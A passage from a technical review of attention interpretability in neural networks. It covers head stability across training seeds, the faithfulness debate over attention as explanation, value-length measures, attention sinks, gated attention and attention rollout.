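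Qian and Qian then ran the whole procedure on 72 systems with past outputs, making 5,184 choices with neural networks and 5,184 with linear regressions. The choices were wrong in 38.46% of cases with the networks and 37.50% with the regressions. With two candidate delays, guessing would be wrong half the time. The ratio was above 1 in only 84 of the neural cases and 96 of the linear ones, and all of those choices were correct. These tests were deliberately hard, with training sets as small as 16 observations and held-out sets as small as 8. In an easier version with larger sets, 99.74% of the choices were correct.

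In a separate test with neural networks and no past outputs, the small held-out sample reversed the correct order of the trained networks in 9.95% of cases. Both the networks' order and the final choice were wrong in only 2.82%. More held-out data would therefore have prevented most of the errors.

The ratio $\tau$ is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Across the hard tests, the share of wrong choices fell as $\tau$ rose (rank correlation −0.905). But computing $\tau$ requires the ideal errors, which are unknown for real data. The ratio also includes the sampling errors of the comparison being judged, so some association with wrong choices is built in.

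### A correct delay that the forecast doesn't use

Some forecasting models estimate the delay along with the prediction. Qian and Qian trained networks to produce both, with shared early layers but separate final ones, so the forecast did not have to use the estimated delay. They altered different parts of the input history and measured how the forecast changed. The forecast could depend mainly on parts of the history other than the one at the estimated delay, even when the delay was recoverable and both outputs were accurate. When they made the estimated delay control which inputs the forecast could use, the forecast's dependence on the history matched that delay substantially better, with no loss of accuracy.

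Accuracy tests alone would not reveal that a model predicts correctly from the wrong part of the past. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find that current evaluations still mostly measure accuracy on the final task rather than how models retain and retrieve the past.

### Attention patterns across training runs

Natural text has no known true lag, so researchers can't check a language model's attention weights against the process that produced the data. But they can train the same architecture on the same data several times and see whether the same patterns return. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that fixes the run's random choices, including its starting parameters. Since the order of the heads in a layer is arbitrary, researchers have to match heads between runs before comparing them.

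Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across training runs for 26 small transformer designs. They trained each design with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and 12-layer models the size of GPT-2-small 5 times. They treated each head's attention weights on a prompt as a vector and compared it with the vector for every head in the same layer of another run, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They averaged the similarities over 100 prompts, kept the head's best match in each run, and averaged those matches over the runs.

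In a design with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper designs had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Searching all layers for a match raised the scores slightly without changing the pattern.

A score of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative and the first token always attends fully to itself. Take one head that always attends only to the current token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the context. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

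$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T}{T}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. Part of the fall could simply reflect this lower baseline. They also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more, which makes a good match there easier to find by chance.

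The comparison between two optimizers avoids most of these difficulties. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the parameters in a separate step during training, clearly raised head stability in the 8- and 12-layer models but left perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, nearly unchanged. A training choice can therefore change how reproducible the attention patterns are while barely affecting prediction.

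Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream across runs. This is the running vector at each position to which the layers add their outputs. It was more stable than the heads, which may help explain how runs with different heads reach similar predictions. But they measured it with a different similarity score, which ignores rotations of the vectors, so the scores for the residual stream and the heads aren't directly comparable.

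### Roles that return in different places

Attention heads with the same role may form in different places in different training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. He used four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds for each. These heads emerged at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

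This role is a favourable case for recurrence because it is simple and useful to almost any language model. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a more specific role, attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb". Across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, the ability to distinguish meanings developed in much the same way, but the layer containing the key heads varied markedly. Removing candidate heads from this model impaired the ability, so the heads contributed to it. But none of them kept its behaviour when the researchers changed word positions and parts of speech, so their role was less general than it first appeared.

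Trott tested only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, and two heads with the same pattern may pass on different information. All three studies also used models far smaller than current commercial ones. Developers of commercial models rarely release several training runs, so it is unknown whether attention patterns become more or less reproducible at that scale.

### What one training run can support

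In machine learning, underspecification means that the training data and the accuracy score leave many different models equally acceptable. The weights of a finished model are still fixed, so an account of how a hospital's model reached a diagnosis can be correct even if a second training run would have produced different heads. But the same account would be poor evidence about the disease. Bali and colleagues make this point about models trained on medical data, and ask for consistency across random seeds before anyone treats a model's internal structure as an explanation of the illness.

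Forecasters can apply such a check directly to lag coefficients, which don't need to be matched across runs because lag 2 refers to the same past step in each one. In *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems*, Barić and Horvatić (2026) train their network repeatedly on the same data with different seeds. They plot only the coefficients whose mean across runs is, in absolute value, more than 1.95 times their standard deviation. They present this as a conservative filter, not a formal statistical test.

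The filter can discard a real effect when correlated lags substitute for each other. Suppose that in five runs lag 1 has a coefficient of 0.5 and lag 2 has a coefficient of 0, and in five others the values are swapped. Each coefficient has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.26, so the filter removes both, although their sum is 0.5 in every run. Testing the sum as well would preserve the finding that the recent past matters.

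Checking whether coefficients agree across training runs can also leave a wrong coefficient in place if every run makes the same substitution. In the example with a true delay of two steps, a linear forecaster that sees only the previous output and the previous input would learn coefficients of about 0.59 and 0.28 from any long enough series. Retraining with new seeds would reproduce both almost exactly. Adding the input from two steps back would expose the error, because the coefficient of the previous input would then fall to about zero.

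## The dispute over attention as explanation

From 2019 onwards, researchers argued about whether a trained model's attention weights explain its predictions. Those weights are fixed, although another training run might produce different ones. The researchers disagreed partly because they used "explanation" in two senses. A faithful explanation reflects what the model used, while a plausible one only has to convince people.

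Suppose a classifier has learned to call a film review negative whenever it contains the word "Tuesday". A heat map that highlights "Tuesday" is faithful because it shows what the classifier used, whether or not the prediction is correct. It is not plausible, because a human reader would not consider the word relevant. A heat map that highlights "waste" would be plausible but not faithful. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, call attention faithful if most of it falls on words that a human reader judges relevant to the decision. This criterion tests plausibility, so the heat map that highlights "Tuesday" would fail it despite being faithful.

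### Two premises about faithful weights

Jain and Wallace argue that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how important each word is (the agreement premise). They also argue that different weights should lead to a different prediction (the sensitivity premise), since otherwise the alternative weights would explain the prediction equally well.

They tested both premises on small networks that classified texts, answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. In each network, an encoder turned each word into a vector, a single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and an output layer turned the sum into a prediction. The main encoder was recurrent. It read the text word by word in both directions and updated a running vector, so the vector at each word could reflect the whole text. For comparison, they used a simple encoder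 that processed each word separately. They call it an averaging encoder because the attention layer then takes a weighted average of individual words.

Such networks are now part of the field's history, and results about them don't necessarily apply to large language models. But the arguments about what counts as an explanation are the same for both.

### Agreement with gradients and word removal

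Jain and Wallace compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word and rerunning the network.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by the other measure, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, $\tau = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order. $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average $\tau$ for some of their tasks.

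| Task and predicted class | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Baseball or hockey (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Type of anemia (acute) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Questions about CNN articles (all) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

For negative film reviews, a $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order 68.5% of word pairs the same way, compared with 82.5% for the averaging encoder. Part of this difference comes from the method. With an averaging encoder and fixed attention, a word's gradient equals its attention weight times a number that depends on the word, so the two rankings are bound to be similar. But leave-one-out, which recomputes the attention weights, also agreed better with attention under the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

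Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text contains many irrelevant words, and that their arbitrary ranking could lower $\tau$. This would also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But on average those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention, except on the task with pairs of sentences. Jain and Wallace attribute the weaker agreement with attention to the recurrent encoder, which mixes information from all the words, while a heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

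### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested the sensitivity premise by shuffling each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the word vectors unchanged, and recording the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had originally had a large weight. In the review that ends by calling the film a waste of time, the median change was 0.006.

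They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for questions). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. Changing the weights of two words from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of 0.37. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. For the review, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output, 0.01.

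The output depended more on the attention weights when a network diagnosed diabetes from a hospital discharge summary. Shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because a few telltale words indicate the diagnosis. When the network found no diabetes, very different weights again gave the same output.

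### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation results convincing but criticize the adversarial weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace chose the adversarial weights separately for each text, without using those parameters, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network's attention layer might be unlikely to produce these weights.

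Wiegreffe and Pinter also consider it unsurprising that the search succeeded. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to one number. For a review of average length, keeping that number and the sum of the weights fixed imposes two equations on 179 weights, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change. This is more freedom than the null-space theorem guarantees, because the theorem keeps the whole output vector of the attention layer fixed.

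They then ran four tests. In the simplest, they replaced the learned weights with equal weights for all words and retrained the network. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are found. Equal weights lowered it from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 for film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and drop the news tasks. This challenges the evidence against sensitivity, because a task that doesn't need attention can't show whether attention is informative where it is needed. However, a heat map of the news classifier would look just as persuasive, and it wouldn't show readers that equal weights work almost as well.

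Another test compared the attention weights of eight networks trained from different random seeds, to measure how much the weights vary without an adversary. This variation provides a baseline for judging how unusual an alternative set of weights is. The weights were fairly stable on short film-review sentences but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial differences for those patients less impressive.

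The most direct test of the sensitivity premise trained adversaries as complete models. For each text, the adversary $a$ had to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention weights away from the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \operatorname{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

TVD measures the difference between the predicted probabilities, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ determines how much the difference in weights counts. The task was harder because one set of parameters now had to work for all texts. For a sentence that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

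But the adversaries succeeded to a considerable extent. On film reviews, one adversary's weights diverged from the original weights by 0.405 on average, and its F1 score was 0.906, slightly above the original model's. On the diabetes data, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original score of 0.775, and increasing the divergence to 0.646 lowered the score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such results should concern anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction. Tutek and Šnajder add that an adversary trained to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may push its attention weights towards that model's. The experiment may therefore underestimate how different the weights could be.

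### Weights transplanted into a simpler network

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from a trained network, fixed them in a simpler one that processed each word without its context, and then trained the simpler network. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights in the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
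| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple network learned, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. The adversary's weights were usually much worse, except on anemia, where they differed less from the original ones. This counts against the claim, based on the sensitivity premise, that the alternative weights are equally good explanations. The test also provides a way to evaluate weights without the gradients and word removals that the agreement premise relies on, though it doesn't refute the weak correlations.

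The test has two limitations. The recurrent network processed the entire text before computing the weights, so the weights may contain information about its prediction. And weights that help a second network predict don't show that the first network relied on the words they emphasise.

### Erasing attended vectors

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, asking only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, not the important words of the original text. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they again summed to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

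In one design, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. It was tested on questions from Yahoo Answers, which had about six sentences each. In 8.7% of cases, removing only the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision but removing a random one didn't. The reverse happened in 1.3%. The largest weight was therefore informative, but in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because several sentences can each reveal the topic.

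They next removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed. A ranking that puts the important vectors first should need few removals. Ranking by attention worked better than a random order but often worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The fraction of vectors that had to be removed was largest for recurrent encoders, smaller for encoders that combined only neighbouring words, and smallest for models without an encoder, where attention was about as good as gradients or better.

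A short calculation explains why a large weight can have little effect. In these classifiers, the score of a class before the final softmax is a linear function of the attention layer's output. Let $u_j$ be the score that vector $j$ would give the class on its own, $a_j$ its weight, and $\bar u$ the weighted average of all these scores, which is the actual score. Removing vector $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

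$$-\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(u_j - \bar u).$$

If a recurrent encoder has spread the same information over all the vectors, every $u_j$ is close to $\bar u$. Removing any one vector or shuffling the weights then makes little difference.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed words from the input text instead. They tested five encoders, including the transformer BERT, on five classification tasks. Deleting the word with the largest attention weight changed the decision in 8.4% of cases on average with one common form of attention and 5.4% with another. When they ranked words by attention weight times gradient, the figures rose to 11.7% and 8.2%. Even these rates are low, so the decision usually doesn't depend on any single word.

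### Weights with the wrong sign

An attention weight is never negative, but the word it applies to can lower the predicted class's score. Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their vectors on their own would give scores of −1, 3 and 4 for that class. The actual score is the weighted average, 1.2. Without the first word, and with the other two weights rescaled to sum to 1, it would be 3.4. A heat map of the weights would therefore present the main evidence against the prediction as the main reason for it.

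Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the largest attention weight has the wrong sign. They removed the word or image region with that weight and counted the sign as wrong if the model became more confident in its prediction. They averaged over three ways of removing an input, because each might disturb the model differently.

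Raw attention got the sign wrong in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the errors to 2%, 3% and 6%. This improvement is expected because the gradient estimates how the output would respond to a small change in the weight, and removal is a large change of the same kind. In the example, the products are −0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which give each vector the correct sign. Liu and colleagues also found that standard tests of faithfulness, which mainly measure the size of an effect, barely detected these errors.

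### Convincing maps of the wrong words

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured plausibility and faithfulness in the same model. The model predicted what one party in a news sentence feels about another. Annotators had marked the words that express the feeling, and the researchers trained a version of the model to attend to those words. They then showed attention maps to crowd workers, using only sentences that the model had classified correctly both with and without this training.

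In about 700 evaluations, the workers judged 93.3% of the trained maps sensible, compared with 87.9% of the maps from the version without this training. To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one with the greatest influence on the model's confidence. Someone reading the trained map from the largest weight down would have had to check 17 words on average to find this word. The words ranked above it had 68.8% of the attention.

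Zhong and colleagues consider this worse than chance, which they put at 50%, but that figure assumes that attention is spread evenly. If almost all the attention falls on one word out of thirty, the words ranked above a randomly picked word will usually hold almost all of it. The result still shows that people can find attention maps convincing even when they are poor guides to what influenced the model.

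The same training had a different effect on a second set of sentences, about who helps or harms whom. It reduced the number of words to check from about 8 to 2, so the maps became more faithful as well as more plausible. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations explain the difference, because they averaged fewer than two words in these sentences but more than four in the others. Training can also make attention less faithful, so that it no longer reflects the information the model uses, without much loss of accuracy.

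### Evidence from large language models

These experiments are difficult to repeat on a large language model because it has many attention heads in many layers, while the classifiers had a single set of attention weights just before the output. Serrano and Smith also warn that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test when a model chooses among thousands of words, because almost any intervention might change the choice.

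*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention when a language model obeyed and disobeyed an instruction not to use a particular word. It covers the step at which the model either produced or avoided the word, in the group of cases where most failures occurred. The mention of the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A heat map of these averages would look the same whether or not the model obeyed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* therefore treats attention weights as a "routing" signal, which doesn't directly indicate whether the model uses the information. But the averages cover all heads and layers and could hide a few heads that behave differently. The comparison also doesn't change any weights, so it can't determine what would have happened if the model had attended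 more to "Do not".

Joshi and colleagues changed the weights by restricting a language model to a small part of its context, with little effect on the gradable programming tasks. This resembles the evidence against the sensitivity premise, but the excluded tokens had already received little attention, so the result doesn't show that the model would do equally well if its largest weights moved to other tokens.

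### Which claims survive

If an explanation only has to be plausible, the adversarial weights don't count against attention, because several accounts of one prediction can all be convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that only human judgements can test whether an account is convincing. But an attention map that people find convincing may still misrepresent the model, as it did for the sentences about feelings.

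If an explanation has to be faithful, whether attention qualifies depends on what the weights are meant to explain. None of these experiments gives reason to doubt that the weights accurately describe one step of the calculation. In recurrent classifiers, raw attention ranks words by their influence on the prediction better than a random order does, but not reliably. The correlations, the erasures and the sign test all support this conclusion, so it doesn't depend on the disputed adversarial weights. Attention did much better when the encoder didn't mix information between words, so the broad claim in the title *Attention is not Explanation* doesn't hold for every network. For large language models, the averages in *Semantic Gravity Wells* are a reason for caution, but they don't measure how well the weights of individual heads rank the context.

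A stricter requirement is that different weights would have produced a different prediction. Naim and Asher define faithful explanation by this kind of dependence. The trained adversaries don't meet the requirement, since they attend differently from the original models but make nearly the same predictions. However, the requirement can also exclude genuine reasons. In Naim and Asher's example, several passages in a film review would each be enough for a favourable verdict. A classifier may use all of them, yet moving its attention from one to another wouldn't change the verdict.

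## From attention weight to contribution

The weights of an attention head can describe one step of the calculation exactly but still be a poor guide to which earlier input influenced the prediction. A large weight may multiply a very short value vector, so it contributes little to the output. A token's weight also doesn't show how that token changes the weights of all the others. And after the first layer, the vector at a position no longer represents a single word. Researchers have proposed corrections for these problems, but each relies on its own simplifying assumptions.

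### The length of what a head passes on

For each earlier position $j$, a head adds to the vector at position $i$ the term

$$\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O,$$

where $b^V$ is a bias on the values. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose the length of this term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, as a measure of the position's contribution. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.05 adds a term of length 0.035, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds a term of length 0.2. The second position contributes almost six times as much with a seventh of the weight.

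Moving $b^V$ to the end of the layer can change the measure, even though it doesn't affect any prediction. Doubling the value vectors and halving $W^O$ changes neither the measure nor any prediction.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. In the head with the most variation, the length of $f(x)$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator received large weights, but its $f(x)$ tended to be short in the heads that gave it the most weight. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator therefore contributed little, which supports the earlier suggestion that heads attend to it when there is no information to collect. Unlike effective attention, this measure shows the separator's small contribution for inputs of any length.

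BERT also passed on less from common words. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06), so a heat map of the weights would not show the difference.

Length has no sign, however, so it can't show whether a position supports a prediction or counts against it. In the worked example with "what", "a" and "waste", suppose $W^O$ changes nothing and the model scores a possible next word by taking the dot product of the head's output with (1, 2).

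| Token | Weight | Term added | Length | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 0.245 | (0.490, 0) | 0.490 | +0.490 |
| "a" | 0.090 | (0, 0.360) | 0.360 | +0.720 |
| "waste" | 0.665 | (0.665, −0.665) | 0.941 | −0.665 |

"Waste" lowers the score even though it has the largest weight and the longest term. The word that raises the score most, "a", has the smallest weight and the shortest term. Liu and colleagues compared nine methods on whether the top-ranked input has the right sign. Raw attention and weights multiplied by vector length did worst, because neither can give an input a negative score.

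### Why attention collects on one token

The separator in BERT is an attention sink, a position that receives a large attention weight but passes on little information. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, also lists sinks in vision transformers and in models that combine text with images.

A common explanation for high attention weight on the first token is that softmax weights must sum to one even if nothing in the context is relevant. A head that should add nothing therefore has to put most of its weight on a token that contributes little to the output. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has a score of 8 and a value vector of zero, and the others all have a score of 0. The first token then gets 96.8% of the weight, and the head returns only 3.2% of the average of the other value vectors.

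Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require a softmax model to form an attention sink. Each sequence starts with a token that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. The model must return the average of all the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model with a very small error put appreciable weight on ordinary tokens where it should return zero, it would have to map their content to nearly zero. Tokens with different content would then have nearly the same effect on the output at the trigger, where the average has to reflect the difference. The model must therefore put almost all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger.

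For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed total, so it can give every token a weight of zero.

Heads in real models can behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but on ordinary prose attends mostly to the first token.

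Sinks depend on more than the softmax, though. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46.0% in the standard design. When they trained the model to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens of context, the ratio fell to 13.0% with no loss in prediction quality. They conclude that sinks mainly let heads ignore distant text while making short-range predictions. Using queries and keys of 8 entries instead of 128 also lowered the ratio, to 4.1%, perhaps because a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

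### Why the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so the model processes it the same way whatever text follows. In most of the models Sun and colleagues examined, more than 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, meaning extreme values in a few entries of the token's vector. The normalization step before each attention layer then makes these vectors nearly identical, which gives the heads a stable key to attend to.

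In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute attention sinks to a difference in variance between the first token and later ones. A head's output at the first token is a single value vector, while its output at a later position averages several, which reduces its variance. They argue that the feedforward networks greatly amplify this difference and that the resulting imbalance makes a sink necessary. They could create sinks at any chosen position by changing the attention mask or by increasing the variance of the token there.

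These experiments show that such an imbalance can cause a sink, but not that every sink needs massive activations. Sun and colleagues added a second normalization step after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio nearly unchanged at 44.7%. Another form of normalization reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the ratio to 61.0%. The models had learned other ways to mark the first token.

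### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, an explicit switch should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current position's vector:

$$g_i = \sigma(x_i W^g), \qquad \text{gated output}_i = g_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. As *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the gate acts after the softmax, so the attention weights still sum to one.

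In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several gates in a 15-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the average share of attention on the first token and the average over layers of the largest activation.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for every entry of every head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
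| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

A gate removes most of the sink only if it can close almost completely, differs between heads and depends on the position gathering information. A gate on the value vectors doesn't meet the last condition, because it depends on the earlier token. It removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which is further evidence that the two can occur separately. Sun and colleagues got similar results in their own models, where gates that depended on the current vector and differed between heads cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to between 4.5% and 6.4%, while gates that ignored the input left it above 41%.

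Removing the sink may also help with long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then extended the models' context to 128,000. Before the extension, the gated and ordinary models scored about the same on a test of long-context tasks at 32,000 tokens. After it, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt badly to the extension method, but they give no rigorous explanation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that the models developers now deploy differ from these in both type and context length.

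Adding a gate does not make attention weights easier to interpret as contributions. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token at least suggests that a head is inactive, but in a gated model, an inactive head may spread its weight over meaningful words and have its output multiplied by a small gate value, such as 0.02. The length of a term has to include the gate, or it will overstate what the head passed on.

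### The value path and the pattern path

A sink with a value vector of zero contributes nothing by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. But in the example with 100 tokens, removing the sink would make the head's output 31 times as large, because the other tokens would share all the weight. The measure leaves out this effect because it covers only what a token adds to the output given the weights, not how the token changes the weights.

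Differentiating the head's output separates the two effects. Suppose the vector of an earlier token $m$ changes slightly, which changes its value by $dv_m$ and its key by $dk_m$. Its score at position $i$ then changes by $q_i \cdot dk_m / \sqrt{d_k}$. The softmax responds to a change in this score according to

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{im}}{\partial s_{im}} = \alpha_{im}(1 - \alpha_{im}), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{im}} = -\alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{im} \quad (j \ne m).$$

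A higher score raises the token's own weight and lowers every other weight in proportion to its size. If $h_i$ is the head's output, putting these rates into the weighted sum gives

$$dh_i = \underbrace{\alpha_{im}\, dv_m}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{im}\,(v_m - h_i)\, \frac{q_i \cdot dk_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}}_{\text{pattern path}}.$$

The value path is the effect of changing the token's value. The pattern path is the effect of redistributing the weights, which pulls the output towards $v_m$ when the token's score rises. For example, a token might have a weight of 0.2 and a value of 3 in a head whose output is 1. If a change to the token raises its value by 0.1 and its score by 0.5, the value path adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The pattern path adds 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, where 2 is the difference between the token's value and the head's output, so most of the effect comes from the weights.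 If the token's value were also 1, the pattern path would add nothing, however much the score changed.

For a sink with a value of zero, the pattern path is $-\alpha_{im} h_i$ times the change in the sink's score, so changing the score scales the head's output without changing its direction. For example, raising the score from 8 to 8.1 shrinks the output by about 9%.

The formula assumes that token $m$ comes before position $i$. A change at position $i$ itself also changes the query and therefore all the scores at once, which adds

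$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - h_i)\, \frac{dq_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Jain and Wallace's gradients included only the value path through the attention layer, whereas deleting a word and rerunning the network also includes the pattern path. The two measures mostly agreed with each other better than with attention, so the pattern path probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed with attention in those small networks.

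### How much of a word remains at its position

After the first layer, a head's input already mixes information from several tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by differentiating the vector at each position, after each layer, with respect to every input token. They took the length of each gradient as that token's contribution and divided by the total, so the shares sum to one. Since the derivative runs through all the layers up to that point, it includes both the value path and the pattern path.

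After the first layer, the word at a position contributed a median of only 30.6% to its own vector. This median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12, the last. In the first three layers, a position's own word always contributed the most, but by the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30% of positions. Most of the added context came from nearby words, although the share from distant words grew with depth.

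A share of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, the average length of these inputs. The original word can also be identified more reliably than its share suggests. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original embeddings from the last layer's vectors, and the nearest embedding in the sentence was the correct one for 93% of tokens, though this only required telling each word apart from the others in the same sentence. A label such as "waste" on a heat map for a late layer therefore names the right position, but most of what a head reads there may come from other words.

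### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention in later layers back to the input tokens. Both treat the model as a network of paths, with a node for every position in every layer.

Attention rollout first averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer. To represent the vector that each layer carries over at a position, it mixes the averaged weights $W_l$ of layer $l$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which links every position to itself. It then multiplies the results from the first layer upwards:

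$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R_1 = A_1, \qquad R_l = A_l R_{l-1}.$$

Row $i$ of $R_l$ gives how much of each input token reaches position $i$ after layer $l$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results.

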